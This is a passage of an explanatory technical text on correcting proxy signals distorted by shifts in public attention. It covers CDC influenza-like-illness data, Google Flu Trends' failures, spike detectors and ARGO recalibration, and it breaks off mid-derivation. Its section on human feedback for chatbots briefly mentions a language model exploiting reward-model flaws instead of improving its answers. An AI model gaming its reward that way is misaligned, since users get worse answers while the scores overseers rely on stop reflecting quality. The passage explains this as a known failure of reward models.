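# Correcting behavioral proxy data when public attention shifts

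## How attention distorts a proxy signal

A proxy signal is a behavioral measurement that people use in place of a quantity that is slower or more expensive to measure. Counts of Google searches for "flu" can stand in for the number of people who have influenza, and thumbs-up clicks under a chatbot's answers can stand in for how good the answers are. Anyone who relies on a proxy signal needs to check it against a slower, more trusted measurement, called the reference measure here and ground truth in many papers.

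An attention shift is one of the most common reasons a proxy signal diverges from its reference measure. It is a change in public interest, often after news coverage, that moves the proxy signal without an equal change in the quantity it stands for. Much of the statistical work on this problem began with influenza, because the United States has both a very large number of searches and an official weekly series to compare them with.

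### What the CDC reports, and when

The official series is the rate of influenza-like illness (ILI), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes every week. ILI means a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 outpatient providers report each week how many patients they saw with those symptoms and how many they saw for any reason. These reports covered more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season.

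The published figure is visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) as a percentage of all visits, with each state weighted by its population. For the first reporting week of October 2025, CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* lists 41,525 ILI visits out of 2,671,960, or 1.6 percent. CDC compares each week with a baseline set two standard deviations above the average for weeks with little influenza in the last three seasons. In early December 2026, the rate was 4.8 percent against a baseline of 2.9, according to Scripps News' *Flu is spreading across the US. Here's what the CDC is seeing*.

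ILI is a useful but imperfect benchmark. It doesn't require a laboratory test, so a patient with a fever and a cough from another virus counts the same as one with influenza. CDC also publishes its figures late and revises them as more reports come in. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) puts the delay at one to three weeks, but it can be much longer. National reporting stopped for nearly two months during the federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, according to *ED flu visits rise in children* in Becker's Hospital Review.

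A nowcast is meant to fill that gap by estimating the current value of a quantity whose official figure is not yet out. The simplest method is to regress ILI on searches using past weeks, for which both figures exist, and then put this week's searches into the fitted equation.

### Two reasons to search

Some people search for flu symptoms because they are ill, and others because they have heard that flu is going around. Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, built this into their model of COVID-19 searches, treating the total as the sum of one signal from infected users and another from concerned users. The same idea works for any proxy signal:

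$$S_t = N_t + A_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the signal in week $t$, $N_t$ is the need-driven part, which follows the quantity of interest, and $A_t$ is the attention-driven part. Only $S_t$, the sum of the two parts, is observable, and many different pairs of $N_t$ and $A_t$ could produce the same value.

An example with invented numbers shows how attention distorts a nowcast. Suppose each percentage point of influenza-like illness (ILI) produces 10 need-driven searches, in arbitrary units, and curiosity adds a steady 20 in calm weeks.

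| Week | True ILI | Need-driven | Attention-driven | Total searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm week 1 | 1% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Calm week 2 | 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Calm week 3 | 3% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| News week | 2% | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Only the ILI and total columns are available to the person fitting the regression. The three calm weeks lie exactly on a line:

$$\text{ILI} = 0.1 \times S - 2$$

The steady attention-driven 20 does not bias the estimate, because the intercept absorbs it. In the news week, illness is at the same level as in calm week 2, but the attention-driven part doubles to 40, which brings the total to 60. The equation then gives 4 percent, twice the true value. The error is the slope times the rise in attention, 0.1 × 20, or two percentage points. It does not depend on how many people are ill, so the same burst of news in a week with 1 percent ILI would make the estimate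 three times the true value.

The size of the error depends on how attention behaved in the calm weeks. If curiosity searches had risen and fallen with illness, at 10 per percentage point of ILI, the fitted slope would have been 0.05, and doubling attention at 2 percent ILI would have produced an estimate of 3 percent, which is still too high, but by less. Both versions of the calm weeks fit their regression line perfectly, so a good fit on past data is no evidence that a nowcast will stay accurate during a news event.

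Real searches can follow the news far more closely than they follow illness. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) compared US searches for "flu" with news mentions and confirmed cases from March 2009 to March 2010, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The searches had a correlation of 0.85 with the news and only 0.27 with cases. News coverage peaked in the last week of April, but cases peaked in October and November, when searches had already fallen a long way. "Flu" is a very broad search term, and other terms in the same study tracked cases much better. The revised version of the paper (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who feel ill search differently from people who feel well, so the choice of terms might help separate $N_t$ from $A_t$.

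News about other diseases can also distort flu search data. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (2022) describes jumps in flu searches when COVID-19 was prominent in the media, with no matching jumps in the CDC's data on influenza-like illness.

### Doctor visits respond to news as well

So far ILI has served as the ground truth. But going to the doctor is also a behavior, and worried people do it more. *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness* (Stoto, 2012) examines the weeks when the H1N1 virus first made headlines. Between mid-April and May 2, 2009, US searches for "swine flu" rose from 0 to 100 on Google's scale, where 100 is the maximum for the period. In the last of those weeks, ILI visits rose to 2.8 percent, a level more typical of winter.

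The laboratory figures for that week help to separate worry from infection. Laboratories tested 3,911 specimens in one week and 30,020 in the next, and the share that tested positive for influenza rose from 7.1 to 12.3 percent. The number of positive tests therefore grew about thirteenfold, from roughly 280 to roughly 3,700, while the share less than doubled. Stoto attributes most of the surge to patients seeking care and physicians sending in samples, rather than to rapid spread of the virus. The share is also biased, since testing many people with mild symptoms tends to lower it, and nobody knows the true number of infections. Stoto therefore compared several sources with different expected biases and looked for an explanation that fitted them all.

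What counts as an attention shift depends on what is being estimated. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients will come next week should include those who come because they are worried. Their visits add noise to an epidemiologist's estimate of infections, so even a nowcast that predicted visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) perfectly would mislead the epidemiologist.

### Four disturbances

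When a proxy signal suddenly doubles, attention may have risen for a few days or a whole season, the relation between signal and target may have changed permanently, or different people may be producing the signal. The cause matters because the remedy for one problem can make another worse. Discarding extreme values works for a brief spike, but after a permanent change it discards the most informative data. Refitting the regression helps after a permanent change, but after a brief spike it can make the slope too flat, so the next real outbreak looks smaller than it is.

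England had a clear example of a brief spike in 2022. On December 2, the UK Health Security Agency announced that five children under 10 had died after infections with group A streptococcus, a bacterium that usually causes nothing worse than a sore throat. Creavin, Kipping and Hay (2026), in *Dynamics of public health messaging and healthcare activity in children*, found that searches for "Strep A" rose from 3 to 63 percent of their five-year maximum that day, then fell to 31 percent within two days. A second announcement and more coverage drove them to the maximum on December 6, before they gradually fell. Children's sore-throat consultations with family doctors nearly tripled in the week after the first announcement, from 54.2 to 151.2 per 100,000. Severe infections were unusually common that winter, so some of the rise in consultations reflected medical need. Comparing daily data with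 announcement dates exposes such a spike, because infections do not increase twentyfold in a day.

An attention-driven rise that lasts a season is harder to recognize, because a real epidemic also builds and fades over months. In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends, Google's since-discontinued influenza nowcast, overestimated a flu season that was in fact severe, amid what Yang and colleagues call an unprecedented surge of search activity. Distinguishing worry from illness takes several weeks of reference data. If worry is inflating the signal, the nowcast will repeatedly exceed those data while interest lasts.

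Sometimes the old relation never comes back. Suppose that after a frightening winter, people who fall ill search twice as much as they used to. In the invented example, 2 percent ILI now produces 40 need-driven searches instead of 20, so the total is again 60 and the old equation gives 4 percent, even though attention is at its calm level. In its section on drifting, the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* attributes such changes either to people using a system differently or to changes in the system itself, as when Facebook raised the length limit on status updates. The relation can also weaken. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, people largely stopped using the protest hashtags once everybody knew the topic, so hashtag counts fell while the protests intensified. If the slope is still different when refitted to reference data from a quiet period after the news has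 died down, the change is lasting.

Finally, the mix of people who produce the signal can change. Salganik gives the example of the 2012 US presidential election, when the proportion of political tweets written by women varied from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter could have been only a change in who was tweeting. Stoto cites an analysis of 18 hospital emergency departments in which visits by children rose 19.7 percent and visits by adults 1.0 percent during the first week of H1N1 news in 2009. The share of those children who were admitted fell from 23.2 to 17.6 percent, which suggests that many of the additional children were not very ill. Breaking the signal down by age, place or type of user reveals changes of this kind that the total hides.

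### Human feedback as a proxy signal

The quality of a chatbot's answer is harder to measure than influenza, so developers rely on human feedback, such as ratings, comparisons or reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In one example, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers Jacob Zuma, the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any response by predicting what people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model under strong pressure to score well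 can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with scores $r(x, y_w)$ and $r(x, y_l)$, it sets the probability of the choice at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

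Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to a logistic regression on score differences.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, because adding 5 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike 3 percent ILI. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

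Suppose that the score behind people's choices is, like search volume, a sum of two parts, one for quality and one for the public's excitement that month. If excitement adds the same amount to both responses, it cancels out of the difference. Thumbs-up clicks, which people give to one response at a time, could still rise across the board. If excitement favors one response, perhaps because that response mentions a subject in the news, it does not cancel. For example, a response that leads by 1 on quality would win 73 percent of comparisons, but if its rival gets a bonus of 2 for topicality, the better response wins only 27 percent. A reward model that fits those choices well will rank the worse response higher, and the language model will learn to write more like it.

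People then rate the new responses, and those ratings can become the next round of training data. An influenza nowcast has much less influence over the searches it uses, and its errors become clear once the CDC publishes its figures. There is often no comparable report on the quality of an answer.

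## 2008–2013: Google Flu Trends and its spike detectors

Google opened Flu Trends to the public in November 2008. The service used searches to estimate current levels of influenza-like illness (ILI). *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013) describes the service's purpose as providing a daily estimate two weeks before the official figures come out. Flu Trends failed badly twice in the next five years. In the spring of 2009 its estimates were far too low, and in January 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

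### How the original model worked

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) started with weekly counts for the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They divided each count by the number of all searches in the same place that week. The resulting query fraction corrects for the growth of Google. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were separate candidates.

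Ginsberg and colleagues then tested every candidate alone, in each of the nine regions for which the CDC published ILI, with this regression:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, $Q$ is the query fraction, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds. For each query, the team fitted the equation to 96 weeks of data, used it to estimate another 32 weeks, and correlated those estimates with the CDC's figures. They repeated this with a different 32 weeks held out each time, which gave four correlations for each of nine regions, or 36 per query. They then ranked the queries by average correlation. The procedure required 450 million regressions and did not use any knowledge of influenza.

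To choose how many queries to keep, Ginsberg and colleagues added the fractions of the top-ranked queries together, one query at a time. The sum matched held-out weeks best with 45 queries, and the match got sharply worse when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations". They used the summed fraction of the 45 queries as $Q$ in one final regression, fitted to 1,152 points (128 weeks in nine regions). On 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

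Queries about the Oscars and high school basketball reached the top 100 because people type them in winter. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some good matches are bound to be coincidences. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) called Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector" in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

Because the fractions are summed, queries also have no individual weights, and each counts in proportion to how often people type it. A single popular query that stops tracking flu can therefore distort the estimate. Because $P$ and $Q$ are both small, the equation is roughly $P \propto Q^{\beta_1}$. With a slope of 1, a surge that raises flu searches by half also raises the estimate by half, which adds half a percentage point when ILI is at 1 percent and three points when it is at 6 percent. The same proportional surge therefore causes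 the largest absolute error at the height of a severe season. Ginsberg and colleagues warned at the outset that panic among healthy people could exaggerate the estimates.

### The missed wave of 2009

Flu Trends estimates ran low in spring 2009, even though news of H1N1 influenza sent searches for "swine flu" soaring that April. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found a correlation of only 0.29 between the estimates and the CDC's figures from late March to early August. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found that Flu Trends registered about 3 percent of the national excess in ILI above its normal level during that wave. In New York City, ILI reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New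 York State peaked at 1.4 percent. Worried people were quicker to see a doctor that spring, and the effect on the reference figures may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

The model's queries did not include "swine flu", because that term had not tracked ILI in earlier seasons. Cook and colleagues found that 48 percent of the model's search volume came from queries about complications, such as "pnumonia" (a common misspelling) and "symptoms of bronchitis", and people typed these less during the pandemic than the amount of illness would have predicted. The virus also spread in spring and summer, when people who fall ill may use different search terms.

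Google replaced the model on September 24, 2009. The new version used the same method, but Google added the first months of the pandemic to the fitting data and included rarer queries. The number of queries grew from about 40 to about 160, and the share of search volume from queries about flu symptoms rose from 8 to 69 percent. The new model's correlation for the first wave was 0.95, as expected, since Google had fitted it to those weeks. The second wave was a better test because most of it came after the refit, and the correlation was 0.985.

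Cook and colleagues excluded the weeks of April 27 and May 3, 2009 from these figures because of the "tremendous media attention", so the evaluation omits the weeks in which an attention shift was most likely to distort the estimates. The update may have made the model more sensitive to news coverage. It raised the share of search volume from queries containing "flu" from 2 to 38 percent, and during the pandemic year searches for "flu" on its own followed news coverage much more closely than they followed cases.

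### How a spike detector works

When Google launched Flu Trends, the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries as an example, and searches for it rose immediately. Google kept the list of queries secret and relied on spike detectors to handle sudden surges. These compared the latest counts with the range expected from past variation and removed sharp rises as "inorganic". Copeland and colleagues write that Google knew by 2008 that most news-driven spikes last three to seven days.

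They give no formula, but a simple detector of this kind could be

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - m_t}{s_t}, \qquad \text{remove } x_t \text{ if } z_t > 3$$

where $x_t$ is the number of searches in week $t$, and $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the last four values that the detector kept. Suppose that searches in the first four weeks were 48, 52, 49 and 51. Their mean is 50 and their standard deviation 1.8, so the detector removes anything above 55.5 in week 5. The table continues this invented series in three ways.

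| Week | Brief news spike | Season of worry | Limit during the season of worry | Sudden real outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 (removed) | 55 | 55.5 | 70 (removed) |
| 6 | 50 | 59 | 59.3 | 100 (removed) |
| 7 | 49 | 66 | 66.8 | 110 (removed) |
| 8 | 51 | 76 | 76.9 | 100 (removed) |
| 9 | 50 | 90 | 91.6 | 80 (removed) |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 113.1 | 60 (removed) |

The detector handles the brief spike as intended, but it lets through the whole season of heightened worry, in which searches double. Every value it keeps becomes part of the history for the next week, so the limit rises with the searches. The detector can never catch a steady climb once it is under way, because when searches rise by equal steps, each new value is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the previous four, regardless of the size of the steps.

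The detector discards all six weeks of the real outbreak because removed values never enter the history, so the limit stays at 55.5. A nowcast that used only the remaining data would show no outbreak that winter.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the detector uses only the size and speed of a rise, and a scare can match an epidemic in both. At two standard deviations, the limit in week 5 drops to 53.7 and the detector removes the entire season of worry, but it would also remove any real flu season that grew at the same pace. Google could instead have readmitted any surge that lasted more than a week, on the grounds that news spikes are over by then. The detector would then remove only the first week of a real outbreak, but that week matters because a nowcast is only a week or two ahead of the CDC. The rule would also readmit a long season of worry.

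### The winter of 2012–13

The 2012–13 flu season came early and was moderately severe. ILI peaked at 6.07 percent in the week of December 23 and then fell. The Flu Trends estimate kept rising for three more weeks, reaching 10.56 percent for the week of January 13, when the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent. Copeland and colleagues reported that the largest earlier error since the launch was 1.13 percentage points and the average was 0.30. They must mean the 2009 model's recalculated estimates, because the original model's estimates were an average of 1.4 points too low during the pandemic. The spike detectors did not help because Google had designed them for short surges, and this surge lasted all season.

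Google cared more about when a season started and peaked than about how high it went, but Flu Trends estimated the timing poorly too. Olson and colleagues found that it signaled the start of the season eight weeks early nationally and eleven weeks early for New York City. Its late peak is more excusable, because patients make fewer ordinary visits at Christmas, which pushes up the percentage of visits that are for ILI, as Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) point out in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. The number of ILI visits didn't peak until the second week of January, a week before Flu Trends did.

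Throughout this period, the nowcast correlated very well with the reference measure. Olson and colleagues calculated an $R^2$ of 0.90 for the season, meaning that a straight line through the weekly pairs accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a nowcast that is always exactly double the truth correlates perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking the start, peak and cumulative size of each epidemic.

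Copeland and colleagues report that Google also stopped refitting the model after 2009 because it kept doing well, although Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that annual updates would continue. Copeland's team compared the live model with four alternatives to find out what would have worked better. These were the same model refitted to data from 2003 to 2012, Lasso, Elastic Net, and a Bayesian structural time-series model (BSTS). Lasso is a regression that gives each query its own weight and sets most of the weights to zero. Elastic Net is a variant of Lasso that tends to keep more of the queries that move together. BSTS estimates trend and seasonal pattern alongside the effect of the searches.

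| Week beginning | CDC | Live model | Refitted | Lasso | Elastic Net | BSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 23, 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 6.74 | 5.26 | 4.18 |
| Dec 30, 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 6.03 | 5.15 | 5.38 |
| Jan 6, 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| Jan 13, 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 6.88 | 5.82 | 6.27 |
| Jan 20, 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 6.35 | 5.39 | 6.27 |
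| Average error | – | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

*ILI in percent of doctor visits. The bottom row gives the mean absolute error over the five weeks, in percentage points.*

Refitting alone would have removed about 39 percent of the error in the week of January 13, and Elastic Net about 78 percent. Every alternative was still too high that week, by 29 to 82 percent. Elastic Net and BSTS were too low in the week of December 23, when the CDC's figure peaked, so part of their advantage in January may come from giving lower estimates in general. All four reached their highest value in January, while ILI was falling. Better weights reduced the false peak but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the surge affected many flu-related queries at once. Google ran this comparison after the season, when it already knew which error it wanted to avoid.

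### News coverage or changes to Google's search engine?

*Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* (Weiss, 2013) quotes a Google blog post in which engineer Christian Stefansen blamed news coverage of the severe season for keeping people searching for flu terms for an extended period. He wrote that flu-related searches in early 2013 were at a record high. Copeland and colleagues also blamed news coverage and proposed using a measure of news volume to damp the affected queries.

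Lazer and colleagues accepted that a media panic may have contributed but doubted that it was the main cause. Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, a period that included the quiet winter of 2011–12. The researchers also noted that the 2009 version of the model had made no comparable error during two earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone from a general flu query to one about treatments. In February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends.

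Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, also criticized the chart that Google had offered as evidence. The chart was supposed to compare news volume with prediction errors from 2004 on, but its news data seem to start only in 2010, after both of the earlier scares. It also showed errors in percentage points, which makes estimates for a mild season look more accurate than they were. In the first week of 2012, a gap of only 1.1 points meant that the estimate was about 65 percent above the CDC's figure.

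Earlier scares provide only limited evidence that Google Flu Trends could withstand heavy news coverage. Google built the 2009 model after the bird flu scare and the first weeks of swine flu, then calculated estimates for those periods retrospectively. It had chosen the model's queries because they matched ILI over those same years, so a query that jumped with the headlines would probably not have been selected. The model ran live in the autumn of 2009 and slightly underestimated the pandemic's peak, but news coverage had been heaviest in April.

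The overestimate of 2011–12 may have had another cause. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, written with members of Google's Flu Trends team, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the model and examined 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012 in which it overestimated flu rates. On average, 24.5 percent of the signal came from the query "rsv", the abbreviation for respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection. "Flu symptoms" supplied 17.5 percent. Their version used its own query data and may differ from the live service, but it shows how one query about another illness can distort the summed signal, even without news coverage or a redesigned search page.

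Flu Trends ran high in 2011–12, and its errors were much larger the following winter. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found a mean squared error across the country and its regions of 0.35 in 2011–12 and 5.85 in 2012–13, or typical errors of about 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. By Google's figures, the live estimate was 1.3 times the CDC's in the week of December 23, 2012, 1.9 times a week later and 2.3 times a week after that. Ordinary doctor visits fall at Christmas, which raises the CDC's percentage and lowers the December ratio, but probably not by enough to account for the whole jump. The search changes Google had announced in June 2011 and February 2012 would explain a lasting excess much better than one that grew this quickly. They could have amplified a scare, though, if each worried query led to suggestions for more.

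The regional evidence from that season supports both sides. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) compared Flu Trends with CDC data through the end of December, when flu had already been leading the national television news. In New York and New Jersey, the Southeast and the Great Lakes states, the estimates were close to the CDC's early in the season and drifted upward in December as coverage intensified. In three other regions, including the one around Texas, they were too high from the start. The ratio between the two series changed little in most regions, so a constant percentage error describes the data through December about as well as a news effect does. The comparison ends just before the national ratio jumped.

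Martin and colleagues provide evidence that Flu Trends exaggerated changes in ILI even before the winter of 2012–13. When its estimate rose by 10 percent from one week to the next, ILI typically rose by only 6.5 percent. Data from before that season gave almost the same result, 6.6 percent. The exaggeration varied widely by region. Over the three seasons from 2010 to 2013, a 10 percent rise in the estimate corresponded to a 3.5 percent rise in ILI in New England and a 10 percent rise in the region covering Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska. A nationwide change to Google's search engine would not by itself produce so large a difference. Local news might have contributed, as Boston declared a public health emergency over flu in January 2013, but differences between the regions' epidemics might also explain it.

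Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, looked for signs of social influence in the shape of the search curves. They used the Bass model, a 1969 marketing model of how new products spread, which separates people who act independently from people who copy others. Copying was stronger in the US searches of 2012–13 than in those of 2011–12, and a similar contrast appeared in Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. A serious flaw in the test weakens this apparent support for Google. Influenza also spreads from person to person, so a fast epidemic could produce the same curve even if every searcher were ill. Ormerod and colleagues also treat 2011–12 as a season in which Flu Trends was accurate, although Lazer and colleagues calculated that it overshot by more than 50 percent.

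Two overlapping errors explain this evidence better than one. Lazer and colleagues are probably right that Flu Trends had a lasting upward bias from 2011 on, whether because of changes to the search engine, queries unrelated to flu, or both. Google is probably also right that news coverage caused much of the additional surge around New Year 2013. Nobody outside the company could test this directly, because Google released neither the list of queries nor its news data.

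Google introduced its damping of news spikes and Elastic Net at the same time, so the next season's estimates can't be used to separate their effects. In the six weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had estimates from both versions, the new ones were 12.4 percent lower on average. The revised model still exceeded the CDC's figure in 23 of its first 31 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

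## 2014–2015: ARGO and weekly recalibration

The errors of Google Flu Trends were easy to predict. When the estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that anyone with the CDC's recent figures could have removed much of this error. They combined the Flu Trends estimate with those figures, Flu Trends' own recent errors and seasonal terms. In weeks they had not used for fitting, the combined model missed the CDC's eventual figure by 0.232 percentage points on average, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends alone.

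A model without search data, using only the season and the CDC's earlier figures, had an average error of 0.311 points. Official data therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement, and searches accounted for the rest.

Recalibration means refitting the relation between a proxy signal and its reference measure each time new reference data arrive. Analysts don't need to know why the signal drifted, which is especially useful when the cause is disputed, as it was for Flu Trends. But a refit can correct for an error only after reference data reveal it.

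### The first weekly refits

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, refitted a model every week on a short window of recent data, with and without the Flu Trends estimate as an input. From January 2010 to September 2013, adding Flu Trends lowered the average error by 16.0 percent when the model used the last 32 weeks, by 21.3 percent with 16 weeks and by 52.7 percent with four. The four-week reduction was so large mostly because the model without searches did poorly with that little data. Its median error was 0.137 points, against 0.095 with 16 or 32 weeks, while the model with searches got only slightly worse.

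That model still used Flu Trends as a single number, so refitting could change the weight it received but not what went into it. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) instead used the 100 individual queries that had best matched influenza-like illness (ILI) up to March 2009, gave each its own coefficient, and refitted all the coefficients every week with Lasso. The model used the CDC's figures only as the target for refitting, and did not use last week's ILI to estimate this week's.

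In the 2012–13 season this model had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for Flu Trends. It still overestimated the season's peak, at 7.7 percent against the CDC's 6.1. Two weeks later, when the CDC's figures had shown the error, the refit gave less weight to queries about "flu incubation" and more to "flu symptoms". The weights shifted in a similar way over the whole period from 2009 to 2013, as "is flu contagious" lost weight and "expectorant" gained it. That makes sense, because people searching for a cough medicine are probably more likely to be ill than people asking whether flu is contagious.

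### How ARGO works

ARGO ("AutoRegression with GOogle search data") estimates ILI from past ILI as well as searches. Yang and colleagues derive it from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen quantity depends on its own recent past and each observation depends only on the quantity's current value. Here, the unseen quantity is this week's ILI, which is unknown until the CDC publishes it.

Let $y_t$ be the logit of the ILI rate in week $t$, and let $X_t$ be the list of search volumes for that week, in logarithms. ARGO rests on three assumptions:

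1. Illness follows its own past: $y_t = \mu_y + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi_j\, y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Searches respond to illness in a straight line: given $y_t$, $X_t$ is normal with mean $\mu_x + b\,y_t$ and covariance $Q$.
3. Given $y_t$, this week's searches are independent of illness and searches in every other week.

It follows that the best estimate of $y_t$ is a linear combination of past illness and present searches. Yang and colleagues use 52 past weeks, to capture the yearly cycle, and 100 queries:

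$$y_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{52} \alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{k=1}^{100} \beta_k X_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\hat{y}_t$ will stand for the right-hand side without the error $\varepsilon_t$. Each week they refit all the coefficients to the most recent 104 weeks by minimizing

$$\sum_{t} \big( y_t - \hat{y}_t \big)^2 + \lambda \Big( \sum_{j} |\alpha_j| + \sum_{k} |\beta_k| \Big)$$

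There are 153 coefficients and only 104 weeks, so without the second term infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the past perfectly, and most of them would predict badly. The second term is the $L_1$ penalty, which Lasso also uses. With one predictor, scaled so that its squares sum to 1, the penalty moves the ordinary least squares coefficient $\hat{b}$ toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to exactly zero if its magnitude is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.08 becomes 0.

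Yang and colleagues chose this penalty using data from January 2007 to March 2009, before their test period began. It gave errors 36 percent smaller than repeating last week's ILI figure, whereas a penalty on squared coefficients, which shrinks them without removing any, gave errors 17 percent larger. In the test period, ARGO used an average of 14 of the 100 queries a week, while the method of Santillana and colleagues used 38. The difference suggests that many queries mainly repeat information already in recent ILI data.

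### What an attention shift does to the estimate

None of ARGO's three assumptions accounts for news coverage. The model can treat searches driven by curiosity only as random noise, and the third assumption implies that this noise is independent from week to week. Public worry that lasts all winter violates that assumption. The historical terms offer some protection. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applied ARGO to eight Latin American countries, describes them as a way to soften spikes that news reports may cause. The amount of softening can be worked out from ARGO's assumptions.

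Take the simplest case, with one query whose logarithm rises one for one with $y_t$. Let $h_t$ be the forecast from past illness alone, with error variance $\sigma^2$, and let $q$ be the variance of the noise in the query. The best estimate weights each source by its precision, meaning one divided by its variance:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{h_t/\sigma^2 + (X_t - \mu_x)/q}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/q}$$

If the two variances are equal, this is a plain average:

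$$\hat{y}_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_t + \tfrac{1}{2} (X_t - \mu_x)$$

An attention shift that adds $a$ to $X_t$ therefore adds $a/2$ to the estimate. Suppose worry doubles searches while ILI stays at 2 percent. Then $a = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the estimate rises by 0.35 on the logit scale, and the nowcast is about 2.8 percent. A nowcast based on searches alone would be 4 percent.

The same caution causes an error in the other direction when a real outbreak begins. If illness exceeds the historical forecast by $e$, and the weight on searches is $w$, the error of the estimate is

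$$\hat{y}_t - y_t = w\,a - (1-w)\,e$$

apart from ordinary noise. A low weight protects against worry but makes the nowcast slow to register an outbreak, and no value of $w$ removes both errors.

Adding queries does not necessarily help. With 100 queries of this kind, each with its own independent noise, the combined weight on the searches would be 100/101, because 100 queries that rise together would then be overwhelming evidence of illness. An attention shift that moved all of them would pass almost entirely into the estimate. The weight falls back to about one half only if the queries also share a source of noise as variable as the errors of the historical forecast. A regression can detect shared noise only if some was present in the weeks used for fitting, so one fitted to two years without it would give the searches too much weight.

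Refitting then reduces the weight. The following invented example uses one query and refits nothing except $w$. For the past 104 weeks, the historical forecast and the search-based estimate have each had typical errors of about 10 percent, independent of each other, so $w$ starts at one half. ILI then holds steady at 2 percent, exactly as history predicts, but six weeks of worry double the searches. Each week's refit sets

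$$w = \frac{\sum d_t\, e_t}{\sum d_t^2}$$

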